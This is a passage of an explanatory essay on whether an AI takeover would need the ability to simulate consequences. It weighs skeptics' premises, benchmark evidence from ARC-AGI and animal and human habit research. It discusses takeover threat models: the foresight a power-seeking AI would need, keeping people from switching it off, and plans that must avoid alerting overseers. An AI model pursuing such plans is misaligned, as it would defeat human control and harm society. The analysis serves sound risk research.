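# Whether an unprecedented high-stakes plan requires simulating its consequences

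## The skeptic's argument and its terms

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeover is an event in which an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains control that the rest of society cannot reverse. None has happened. Much of the debate over whether one could happen is about whether an AI system would ever pursue power that its makers did not intend it to have. Another doubt is whether an AI system would be competent enough to succeed. The leading systems are based on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn by predicting the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing and then receive further training on instructions and tasks. Such a program might do very well at things people have done and described many times, but still fail at something nobody has done, such as a takeover or an attack on an unprecedented scale.

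A person in a new situation can stop and think through what would happen next. Skeptics doubt that present AI systems can do this reliably, and infer that the most extreme scenarios are beyond these systems' abilities. That inference depends on whether making a new, high-stakes plan requires simulating its consequences, or whether a less demanding method would be enough.

### Four premises

At its strongest the argument runs like this:

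1. A takeover has no precedent in training data. A precedent is a past example, of a whole plan or of one step, close enough for learned behaviour to carry over.
2. Learned habits work only near precedent.
3. Success far from precedent requires counterfactual simulation, which means working out, before acting, what would happen if one took an action in a situation one has not met.
4. Current systems cannot simulate well enough.

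If all four hold, a current system could carry out a takeover only by luck. But it could still attempt something drastic, fail, and do a great deal of damage, and a later system might simulate consequences well.

The third premise makes the second logically redundant. A habit involves no prediction, so if success far from precedent requires prediction, habits fail there. The two premises are still worth separating because a critic can accept the second and reject the third. Such a critic might argue that habits do fail at some distance from familiar cases, but that something other than simulation can replace them. Most of the interesting replies to the skeptic are proposals about what that replacement might be.

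The first premise can also be read as a claim about the whole plan or about each of its steps. A takeover as a whole has no precedent, but people have broken into computer networks, bribed officials and raised money under false names, and they have written about all of it. The skeptic's best answer is that the order and scale of the steps, and the way they affect one another, are new.

The fourth premise depends on what "well enough" means. Suppose a plan has fifty steps, each of which must go as predicted, and each prediction independently has a 95 percent chance of being right. The plan then has about an 8 percent chance of success (0.95^50). At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 60 percent. A planner who can notice an error and change course does far better, but the skeptic has in mind plans that allow little of that, because an early mistake alerts people who can shut the attempt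 down.

### A driver meets a flood

A learned habit is a response triggered by a situation because it worked in similar situations before, with no prediction of its outcome this time. For example, a woman who drives home by the same road every day turns left at the petrol station, but could not say afterwards that she had decided to. A policy is a broader category that covers any rule, learned or written, that maps a situation and a goal to the next action. A sheet of directions taped to her dashboard would also be a policy.

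Suppose a driver finds one evening that the river has flooded the road she usually takes. She would turn left onto it by habit, but she stops and uses what she knows about water, engines and the local hills to predict that the car will probably stall at that depth, while the hill road will be dry but slow. These predictions come from her world model, which is anything in a system that predicts what state follows from a given state and action. Even a crude or inaccurate predictor counts as a world model. When she uses it to predict the results of two options she has never tried, before acting on either, she is doing counterfactual simulation. If she then takes the hill road because she would rather arrive late than not arrive, she is exercising goal-directed control, which means choosing an action because of the outcome she expects from it and what that outcome is now worth to her.

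Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, uses "counterfactual" in a narrower sense. For Pearl, a counterfactual question concerns a case somebody has already observed, such as whether the driver who went into the water and stalled would have got home if she had taken the hill road. To answer it, one uses what happened to infer the background conditions that evening, changes the one decision, and works out the result. In his notation this is the probability P(Y_x | X = x′, Y = y′), the chance of outcome Y under action x given that the action was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. The driver's question at the water's edge is about the simpler P(Y | do(X = x)), the chance of an outcome if she now does x. Pearl classes this as a question about intervention. The skeptic's third premise requires only this forward-looking kind of question.

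The flooded road example also illustrates the main replies to the argument. The driver manages with little or no simulation in the first four rows below, and simulates well in the last.

| Reply | At the flooded road | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known skills combine into new plans | She joins stretches of road she knows into a route she has never driven | Habits work only near precedent (2) |
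| People have already written usable plans down | She follows a diversion the council has posted | A takeover has no precedent in training data (1) |
| Experts recognise what to do | A rescue driver of thirty years sees at a glance that the water is too deep | Success far from precedent requires simulation (3) |
| Small trials replace foresight | She edges in a metre, watches the water rise on the tyre and backs out | Success far from precedent requires simulation (3) |
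| Present systems already predict well | She pictures the stalled car, and she is right | Current systems cannot simulate well enough (4) |

The borrowed plan also gives some reason to doubt the third premise, since whoever drew up the diversion may have done the simulating for the driver. But the example is too favorable to the critics in one respect, because a flood does not change course in response to the driver's plan. When human opponents adapt to a plan, past examples become a worse guide, and a small trial may reveal the plan to them.

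### Who holds which premise

The skeptics quoted below, LeCun, Marcus and Chollet, each make parts of the argument. None of them states the first of its four premises, about precedent for a takeover, in these works, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

Yann LeCun comes closest to making this argument. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs AI Labs, a start-up that has raised over a billion dollars to build systems around world models, so he has both a commercial and a scientific stake in the question. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained in a lecture on 1 April 2026 that almost none of the currently popular AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for that lecture, sorts agents by how they choose an action. A "System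 1" agent maps the state of the world straight to an action and cannot predict its effect. A "System 2" agent uses a world model to predict consequences and searches for actions that accomplish the task. He puts LLM-based agents in the System 1 class, in effect saying that they act on learned habit, and asks why AI systems cannot solve a new problem the first time they see it. He had already supported the third premise in an earlier talk at Columbia. Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reports him saying there that people can reason and plan because they can foresee where a series of actions will lead.

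LeCun also rejects the takeover scenario. He told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that outside mathematics and software development, it repeats knowledge that people have already accumulated. Software is a large exception, because much of the worry about AI attacks concerns attacks on software. His other reasons included that AI advances gradually across many fields and so will not produce a sudden superhuman ruler, which someone could accept while rejecting all four premises.

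Gary Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argued that LLMs lack proper world models, using chess as his main example. Opening moves are stylised and recorded in countless books and databases, so an LLM can continue them from statistics alone. Only twenty positions are possible after White's first move, but by the middle of the game there are billions. Memorised games cover few of these, and LLMs start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then make that very move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher reported forcing illegal moves from OpenAI's o3 model after as few as four moves. This is the pattern the second premise predicts, in which LLMs play well close to familiar examples and fail further from them. Marcus wrote after the launch of GPT-5 that the problem persisted,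 though newer models have since replaced all those tested.

Marcus defines "world model" more strictly than LeCun does, as a persistent, stable, updatable representation of particular entities, like those in a physics engine or a database. He explicitly distinguishes this from a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. LeCun's looser definition, like the one in the driver example, covers such functions. A system could therefore lack a world model by Marcus's standard and still predict the outcomes of its actions fairly well. The illegal moves are evidence against LLMs having a world model under either definition, because a player that has lost track of the board cannot predict the next board either.

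François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well machines adapt to new tasks, stated the second premise in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He describes an LLM as a store of small programs learned from human text. When prompted, it retrieves the program that fits and runs it. He argues that this "memorize, fetch, apply" routine can reach any level of skill given the right training data, but cannot adapt to novelty.

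Quoting that phrase against today's systems omits Chollet's claim, a few lines later, that OpenAI's o-series, its early line of reasoning models, fixes the problem. A steep jump in o3's score on his own benchmark had prompted the claim. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of written reasoning while it works on a task, and so recombines what it knows into something new. But he noted that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and that it could not teach itself to produce and judge such chains, relying instead on examples of reasoning that people had written and experts had labelled. His reservation about checking bears most directly on the fourth premise. Because the chains are in ordinary language, another model has to judge them, whereas a computer program could be run and checked. That judgement may be wrong when the task is far from the training data. A skeptic who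 accepts the o3 result can still argue that, although the system works through possibilities in advance, nothing guarantees that its verdicts are right in unfamiliar situations.

Researchers disagree about the fourth premise more than about any of the others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea of an internal model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman's finding that rats that have learned a maze take shortcuts they have never walked. The survey calls it "contested" whether LLMs have anything similar. *From Tokens to States* (2026) replies directly to LeCun. It argues that tokens, the short chunks of text an LLM reads and writes, are only the model's interface, and notes that models trained on the board games Othello and chess encode the position on the board in their internal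 activations. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes a middle position, that current agents contain pieces of a world model, but these are scattered across prompts, model weights, tools and controller code, and are hard to inspect and update. Even a clean encoding of a chessboard would not fully answer the skeptic, because the fourth premise concerns predictions good enough to steer a long plan among people, and chess has fixed rules and no hidden pieces.

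### Pessimists who accept the same premises

People who accept the second and third premises can still think AI is dangerous. LeCun told his Brown audience that producing actions without predicting their consequences "might be dangerous", and Marcus regards LLMs' lack of world models as a reason not to trust them with anything important. Both have blunders in mind, whereas Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, starts from similar premises and concludes that the danger is extinction.

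Byrnes argues that an AI that does something very impressive must have some way of finding the right actions, and he thinks only two ways work in practice. One is imitative learning, in which a system predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which a system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them, as model-based planners do and as agents trained by reward tend to do. This two-way split is close to the skeptic's third premise. Byrnes attributes almost all of what LLMs can do to imitation, and he concludes that while this remains true they will never get far beyond the human data. But humanity got far beyond its starting point, inventing science and industry with no one to copy, and an AI that could do the same would be worth a fortune. He therefore expects developers to keep going until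 they have one, whether by altering LLMs or by some other design. That system will use consequentialism, which he considers ruthless by default. If he is right, the skeptic's argument is sound only until developers build such a system.

But Byrnes means something extreme by "far". In the discussion under the post, he imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and he predicts that they would not develop new sciences and technologies of their own. He also says that LLMs capture deep knowledge when they answer a question, but he thinks they lack open-ended learning over long periods. A plan to seize power might need much less invention than a new civilisation does, so Byrnes's version of the second premise could be true even if imitation were enough for a takeover. Separately, one commenter argued that training by reward is a growing part of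 LLM development, which weakens the claim that LLMs' abilities come from copying people.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), one of the most detailed statements of the case for concern, includes foresight in its definition of a dangerous system. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It also engages in agentic planning, meaning that it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on its models of the world. And it has strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could use its models to work out, about as accurately as a human, such things as what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off. The system must also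 use the answers in choosing what to do, so a language model that writes out an excellent business plan on request does not qualify.

This is counterfactual simulation in different words, so Carlsmith and the skeptic largely agree about what a dangerous system would need. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, likewise gives the AI in her takeover story a broad understanding of the world that it can apply to novel problems. In 2021, Carlsmith even accepted a version of the fourth premise for existing systems, writing that they lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. But he estimated a chance of around 65 percent that systems with all three properties would become feasible by 2070.

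Unlike the skeptic, Carlsmith counts a system as planning, whatever its mechanism, if its behaviour is close enough to planning that an observer would predict it in the same way. He notes that much of what people do looks more like pulling a hand off a hot stove than like organising a trip, and that all complex thought breaks down into simple if-then steps at some level. So showing that a system consists of learned responses is not enough to show that it lacks foresight.

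## What makes a plan unprecedented for a learned system

No takeover has happened, so the skeptic's first premise is true in one sense. But the argument works only if a takeover is unprecedented in a way that makes learned behaviour fail, and the most familiar definition of being "outside the data" does not identify such cases.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

A model interpolates when a new case lies among the cases it learned from, and extrapolates when the new case lies beyond them. The usual way to make this distinction exact is to use the convex hull of the training data. For a model that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and age, each house in the training data is a point on a plane, and the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Formally, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights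 that add up to one. Many people in machine learning have assumed that models do well inside the hull and badly outside it.

With two features, most new houses fall inside the band. Each further feature, such as the size of the garden, adds a dimension and gives a new house another way to stick out. Suppose the model has seen 1,000 houses, the new one comes from the same market, and the features are independent of one another. On any single feature there are now 1,001 values, and each house is equally likely to have the largest. The new house therefore has a 1 in 1,001 chance of having the largest value and the same chance of having the smallest, which leaves a chance of 999/1001 that it falls in between. The chance that it falls within the observed range on all of d features is

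(999/1001)^d

This is about 0.98 for 10 features and 0.14 for 1,000. A colour image only 32 pixels square has 3,072.

Even that calculation overstates the chance of interpolation, because a case can be within the range on every feature and still be outside the hull. If all the small houses in the data are new, a small old house is outside the hull, even though its size and age are both ordinary. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a sharper theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. The number of examples needed to keep a new point inside the hull grows like 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. At 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies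 near its boundary. In a ball of 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99 percent of the volume is within 1 percent of the radius from the surface.

Real images may vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but the number of examples needed for interpolation can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found this with artificial data that varied in only one way, along a curve winding through many dimensions. They also tested for interpolation in the 512 internal features of a neural network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With 10 features picked at random, 90 percent of new photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. With 20 features the figure was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent.

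So a network that labels new photographs correctly is extrapolating on almost all of them. If "unprecedented" means outside the hull, the skeptic's first premise is true of a takeover, but it is equally true of almost any new photograph. The second premise, that learned habits work only near precedent, is then false. LeCun, a leading skeptic about current AI, is a co-author of this result. His complaint about language models is that they do not predict the effects of their actions, which is compatible with the result because it does not depend on the hull.

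Distance from the training data may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". For example, a new photograph of a cat resembles earlier ones because it has the same subject and was taken with a similar camera.

### Four kinds of novelty

Saying what is new about a case is more useful than just calling it unprecedented. It may be a new combination of known parts, a new part, a new causal rule, or an opponent who has changed. The first container-shipping line involved all four.

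In April 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent a converted tanker, the *Ideal X*, from Newark to Houston with 58 metal boxes on its deck, each a truck trailer body without wheels. Trucks, tankers, cranes and metal boxes already existed. McLean's new combination let a box go from truck to ship to truck without anyone unpacking it. Somebody who understood each part could have predicted much about the whole.

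Stacking shipping containers in a ship required a new corner fitting, strong enough to carry the containers above and shaped so that a crane could grip it. Engineers could not tell from experience with ordinary trailers whether such a fitting would hold, so they had to calculate or test.

Shipping containers changed how a ship's size affected its profitability. When dockers loaded cargo piece by piece, a larger ship spent longer in port, which offset much of the money its size saved at sea. Containers made loading so much faster that very large ships became profitable. A shipowner relying on a lifetime of accurate records would have wrongly forecast the effect of building a bigger ship.

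The opponents also changed their behavior in response to McLean's plan, so their past conduct was a poor guide to what they would do next. Railways complained to regulators, dockers' unions bargained and struck over the jobs at stake, and rival lines bought containers of their own.

The kind of novelty matters for the second premise. In a new combination of familiar steps, each learned response may still be right for its own part of the job. A new causal rule is more dangerous, because the learned response fits the old rule and the system may get no warning that the old rule no longer holds. An imagined takeover looks at first like a new combination, because most of its steps are familiar. The skeptic's best reply is that the scale of the steps and their effects on one another are new, which amounts to saying that scale changes the causal rules. Scale can do this. For example, a hospital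 that loses its computers can send patients to the next hospital, but not if every hospital in the country loses them on the same day.

### Chollet's tests of novelty

Chollet claims that language models fetch memorised programs and cannot adapt to novelty, and, unusually, he built tests to measure this. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

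In ARC-AGI-1, the first of the tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Then o3, the reasoning model that led Chollet to revise his claim, scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

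*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced harder puzzles in the same format, designed so that nobody could memorise them in advance or solve them by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. They mainly test for new combinations of known ideas. At first o3 scored only 3.0 percent. At the end of 2025 Chollet still held that training on ever more text was not enough, and he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that it "has plateaued on true generalization". In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0 percent for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

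ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a player has to explore, form a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Scores improved rapidly within six months.

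| Test | Early score | Score in September 2026 | Source of the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model at the March 2026 release, as rescored in April) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | ARC Prize, Standard harness |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's scores with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*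 points out that many reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard scores.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, have also accused OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort, so picking the best of the six added at most about three points to this result.

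The gap between the harnesses suggests that models were failing partly because they lost their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore come from poor memory during the task as well as from an inability to learn new rules.

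How Astra succeeded also affects which premise the result counts against. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra therefore built a world model in the sense used here, and planning with it is simulation. These results weaken the fourth premise, that current systems cannot simulate well enough, but not the third. A skeptic could even cite them as an example of new situations requiring simulation.

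Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), citing The Decoder, reports that Chollet says progress is twice as fast as he had predicted and now expects AGI sooner. Before publication, he also reviewed ARC Prize's post, which credits Astra with efficiently building causal models of unfamiliar games and reaching goals without instructions, but does not call it AGI. His older, harsher remarks are still being reprinted. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his claim from a 2024 interview that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. His original point about pure memorisation may well be right, but it no longer describes the leading systems, and he is a poor authority for the claim that they cannot adapt to anything new.

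### From puzzles to one-off plans

A good score on a puzzle test can come from practice with the format. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable to this as developers gather training data aimed at them. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 set but scored only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for, and ARC Prize keeps the scored ones private, so the rise in scores on that test is better evidence of adaptation to new rules.

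But mistakes in these games do little harm. A player who tries something useless loses a move and can reset the level. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the time limits in an early version allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore learned from few trials, but it still needed some, and a plan to seize power may not allow any.

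The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. Once a player has the rules right, it can predict the fiftieth step as reliably as the first, and errors do not multiply as they did in the earlier fifty-step plan. The patrols in the maze move, but they do not change their routes when a player works them out. The tests therefore cover new combinations, new parts and new causal rules in a small closed world, but not opponents that adapt to the player.

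In another respect the puzzles are harder than real plans. Their designers removed almost everything a system could have learned by reading and left only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Someone planning an attack on a computer network could work from manuals, source code and accounts of earlier attacks. A system might handle a real plan better than its puzzle score suggests because much of the plan would be familiar.

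Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by Astra and called it vindicating that an OpenAI product builds explicit world models, but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expects many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world, and there is already some evidence for that. Live Science reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared models on workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had beaten heavily on ARC-AGI-3. Office work has plenty of precedent, so a model can apparently become much better at learning the rules of new games without becoming better at familiar jobs.

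## Habits, goal-directed action and the devaluation test

LeCun complains that language-model agents choose actions without predicting their effects, and a good score on a task does not show whether he is right. The same problem arises with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to get the food, or only because pressing was rewarded in that box before. As long as the rat is hungry and likes the food, both explanations predict the same behaviour. Psychologists separate them with a test called outcome devaluation, in which they make the reward worthless after training and check whether the animal stops performing the trained action.

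### Two foods and a lever

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The foods came on separate days in the first of two experiments and alternated within each session in the second.

Next, the researchers taught each rat to dislike one of the foods. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then give the rat an injection that makes it ill. One group learned to dislike the food it had worked for, and a control group learned to dislike the free food. Because both groups went through this treatment, a general loss of appetite could not explain a difference between them.

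Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. If it had produced the disliked food, even a rat acting purely from habit could have learned to press less often. Without food, the rats could rely only on two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produced this food and that the food had become unpleasant.

The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. Further tests, in which rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. So the rats had combined two facts they had learned separately and acted on the result without first trying it out. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) explains that devaluing the pellets should reduce pressing if the rat presses because it knows that pressing causes pellets.

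*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits Dickinson and his collaborators with first showing that, after extensive training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists define that persistence as habit, and people show something similar when they take their usual left turn at the petrol station on a day they meant to go somewhere else.

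### A stored value and a computed one

In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, restated the contrast in terms of reinforcement learning, the theory of how a system can learn to act from rewards. They explained habit as the use of a cached value, a single stored number Q that summarises how much reward an action has tended to bring. In its simplest form, the number changes after each attempt by the rule

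Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Q contains no record of what the reward was. Choosing by such values is model-free control.

Model-based control instead works out the value of an action a when the choice comes up:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to o, and U(o) is what o is worth now.

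Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and every press produces one. After long training, the cached value and the planned value (1 × 1) are both 1. If the pellet then becomes worthless, the planned value drops to 1 × 0 = 0 before the rat touches the lever again. The cached value stays at 1 until the rat presses and gets nothing it values. With α = 0.1, it falls to 0.9 after one such press, 0.81 after two, and 0.9^10, or about 0.35, after ten.

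Neither group gets any food during the test, so a purely cached value would fall equally in both. Evidence for planning therefore requires a difference in pressing between the groups, not just a general decline.

Cached values adapt even more slowly when an action is several steps from its reward. A rat, for example, has to press the lever and then go to the food tray. Daw and colleagues describe a common model-free method that updates an early action towards the cached value of the next step, used as a substitute for the eventual reward. Under that rule, ten worthless meals reduce the value of going to the tray to 0.35, but the value of pressing the lever is still about 0.74 (0.9^10 × (1 + 10/9)). In a chain of fifty steps, the value of the first step would not change until the fiftieth attempt. A system that relied only on such values could not revise a long plan in time if its goal became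 worthless.

Daw and colleagues asked why a brain would keep both methods, and proposed that it uses whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. A planner makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about part of the task can change its estimates for every action that leads to that part. Its weakness is that searching through possible futures introduces some error at each step, while looking up a cached value introduces very little. In their simulations, control of the lever press passed to the cached value after long training, but going to the tray, which is one step from the food, stayed under the planner's control. The planner also kept control of both actions in a harder task with two actions and two foods, which spread the same amount of experience more thinly.

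Rats show a similar pattern, although Daw and colleagues call the evidence about the tray less persuasive. Damage to different brain regions also affects the two kinds of control differently. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while those with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after moderate training.

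This account gives the skeptic's third premise some support, because planning has the greatest advantage when experience is scarce, and nobody has experience of a takeover. But if errors build up with every step of the search, planning is least reliable when the plan is long, for people as well as machines.

### Five failures and a planner that looks habitual

The rat experiments suggest that enough repetition turns an action into a habit, but this has been hard to show in people. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one experiment, with 31 participants, had found that extensive training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. They reported five attempts of their own to show this effect, made between 2011 and 2016, and all of them failed, including two replications of the earlier experiment. It is therefore uncertain whether training on trillions of words would make a language model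 act on habit.

In one of the five, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A white shape on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which pressing the left pedal would prevent, and the right side worked the same way. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the student that this wrist would receive no more shocks. A student acting from habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, but the longer training did not make this more common. The result shows that repeating an action is not enough to make it insensitive to its outcome. It does not show that people lack habits, because 33 trials in one sitting are few compared with years of driving the same road.

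When people keep working for a worthless reward, the test cannot show whether the habit is strong or the planning is weak. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, looked for the cause in how 90 people had learned. In each round, participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own coin box 70 percent of the time and to the other picture's box 30 percent of the time. Suppose a choice leads to the other picture's box, and that box pays out. A model-free learner tends to repeat the choice because it came before a reward, while a model-based learner tends to switch because the other picture is more likely to lead back to the box that paid.

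After 200 rounds, the researchers announced that the container for one colour of coin was full, so further coins of that colour would earn nothing, though each choice still cost a cent. People who had shown more model-based learning were better at holding back from choices that now earned nothing (p = 0.003), while the strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference (p = 0.945). In that experiment, failing the devaluation test was associated with weak planning and had no detectable link to strong habits.

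A planner can also fail the test. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated a rat that had no cached values and chose every action by predicting its consequences. The rat assumed that different rules might hold in different circumstances, so it sorted its experiences into contexts and kept a separate world model for each. It learned to press a lever for food over 30 trials, and then learned that the food caused illness.

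The simulated rat pressed less than a control if both lessons took place in the same surroundings (p < 0.001), but as much as the control if the illness came in different surroundings (p = 0.87). In the second case, it had learned that the food was harmful but had stored this as a fact about another place, so it didn't use the fact when planning whether to press the lever. It could refuse the food when offered it and still press the lever to get it. Researchers had previously taken that combination as proof that an animal was not planning. Garrett and colleagues also found that this false appearance of habit grew with longer training, as real habits are supposed to.

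This matters for the second premise because an AI agent that repeats an action after the action has stopped making sense may be acting on habit, or it may be planning with a world model that lacks a fact the agent learned elsewhere. Organizing the agent's existing knowledge better could fix the world model without improving the agent's ability to plan.

### Between habit and planning

Some systems pass the devaluation test without working through any sequence of events at the moment of choice. Peter Dayan, one of the three who wrote the 2005 paper, had introduced a method of this kind in 1993. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review it and its many later versions. It is called the successor representation. For each state s, the system stores how often it can expect to visit every other state s′ if it goes on behaving as usual, with later visits counting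 for less:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γ^t × 1(s_{t+1} = s′)]

Here the sum is over time steps t, 1(…) is 1 when the system is in state s′ and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later visits. To value a state, the system multiplies each stored expectation by what the state it refers to is worth now, and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

If we ignore discounting and assume that pressing the lever always leads to one meal, the stored expectation is 1. When the meal is worth 1, pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. If the meal becomes worthless, the value of pressing immediately falls to 1 × 0 = 0, as it would for a planner.

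A planner and the simplest successor representation give different predictions when the route to the food changes but the food's value does not. Suppose an experimenter locks the food tray and puts the rat next to it a few times, with the lever out of reach, so that the rat learns the tray is locked. A planner can work out that pressing the lever will not lead to a meal, because the pellet will drop into a locked tray. In the simplest successor representation, the entry for the lever still predicts a meal, because the rat has not pressed the lever since the tray was locked.

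| Method of choosing | Value of pressing after the food becomes worthless | Value of pressing after the rat finds the tray locked |
|---|---|---|
| Cached value | 1 | 1 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 1 |
| Planning step by step | 0 | 0 |

A system with a successor representation has goal-directed control, since it weighs expected outcomes by their current value. But it learns those expectations from past experience, so they become wrong when a causal rule changes. Carvalho and colleagues recommend the method for sets of tasks that have different rewards but the same transitions between states. A system can therefore be goal-directed without being capable of the counterfactual simulation that the skeptic's third premise requires.

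### Devaluing an AI agent's reward

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a choice task written as text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reports that GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. (The two Schulzes are different people.) GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this early evidence of planning is now mainly of historical interest, but it suggests that "learned habit" was never a complete description of language models.

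Schulz and Scheuber raise another possible explanation as an objection to this whole kind of research. A language model's training text includes descriptions of psychological experiments and of how people behave in them, so the model may produce the expected pattern of answers by continuing a familiar kind of text. They examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had run a test that ruled this explanation out.

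Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for AI agents, which they have not run. Their interest is in compulsive behaviour, and they want to know whether it comes from excess habit or from weak goal-directed control. The experiment would have five steps:

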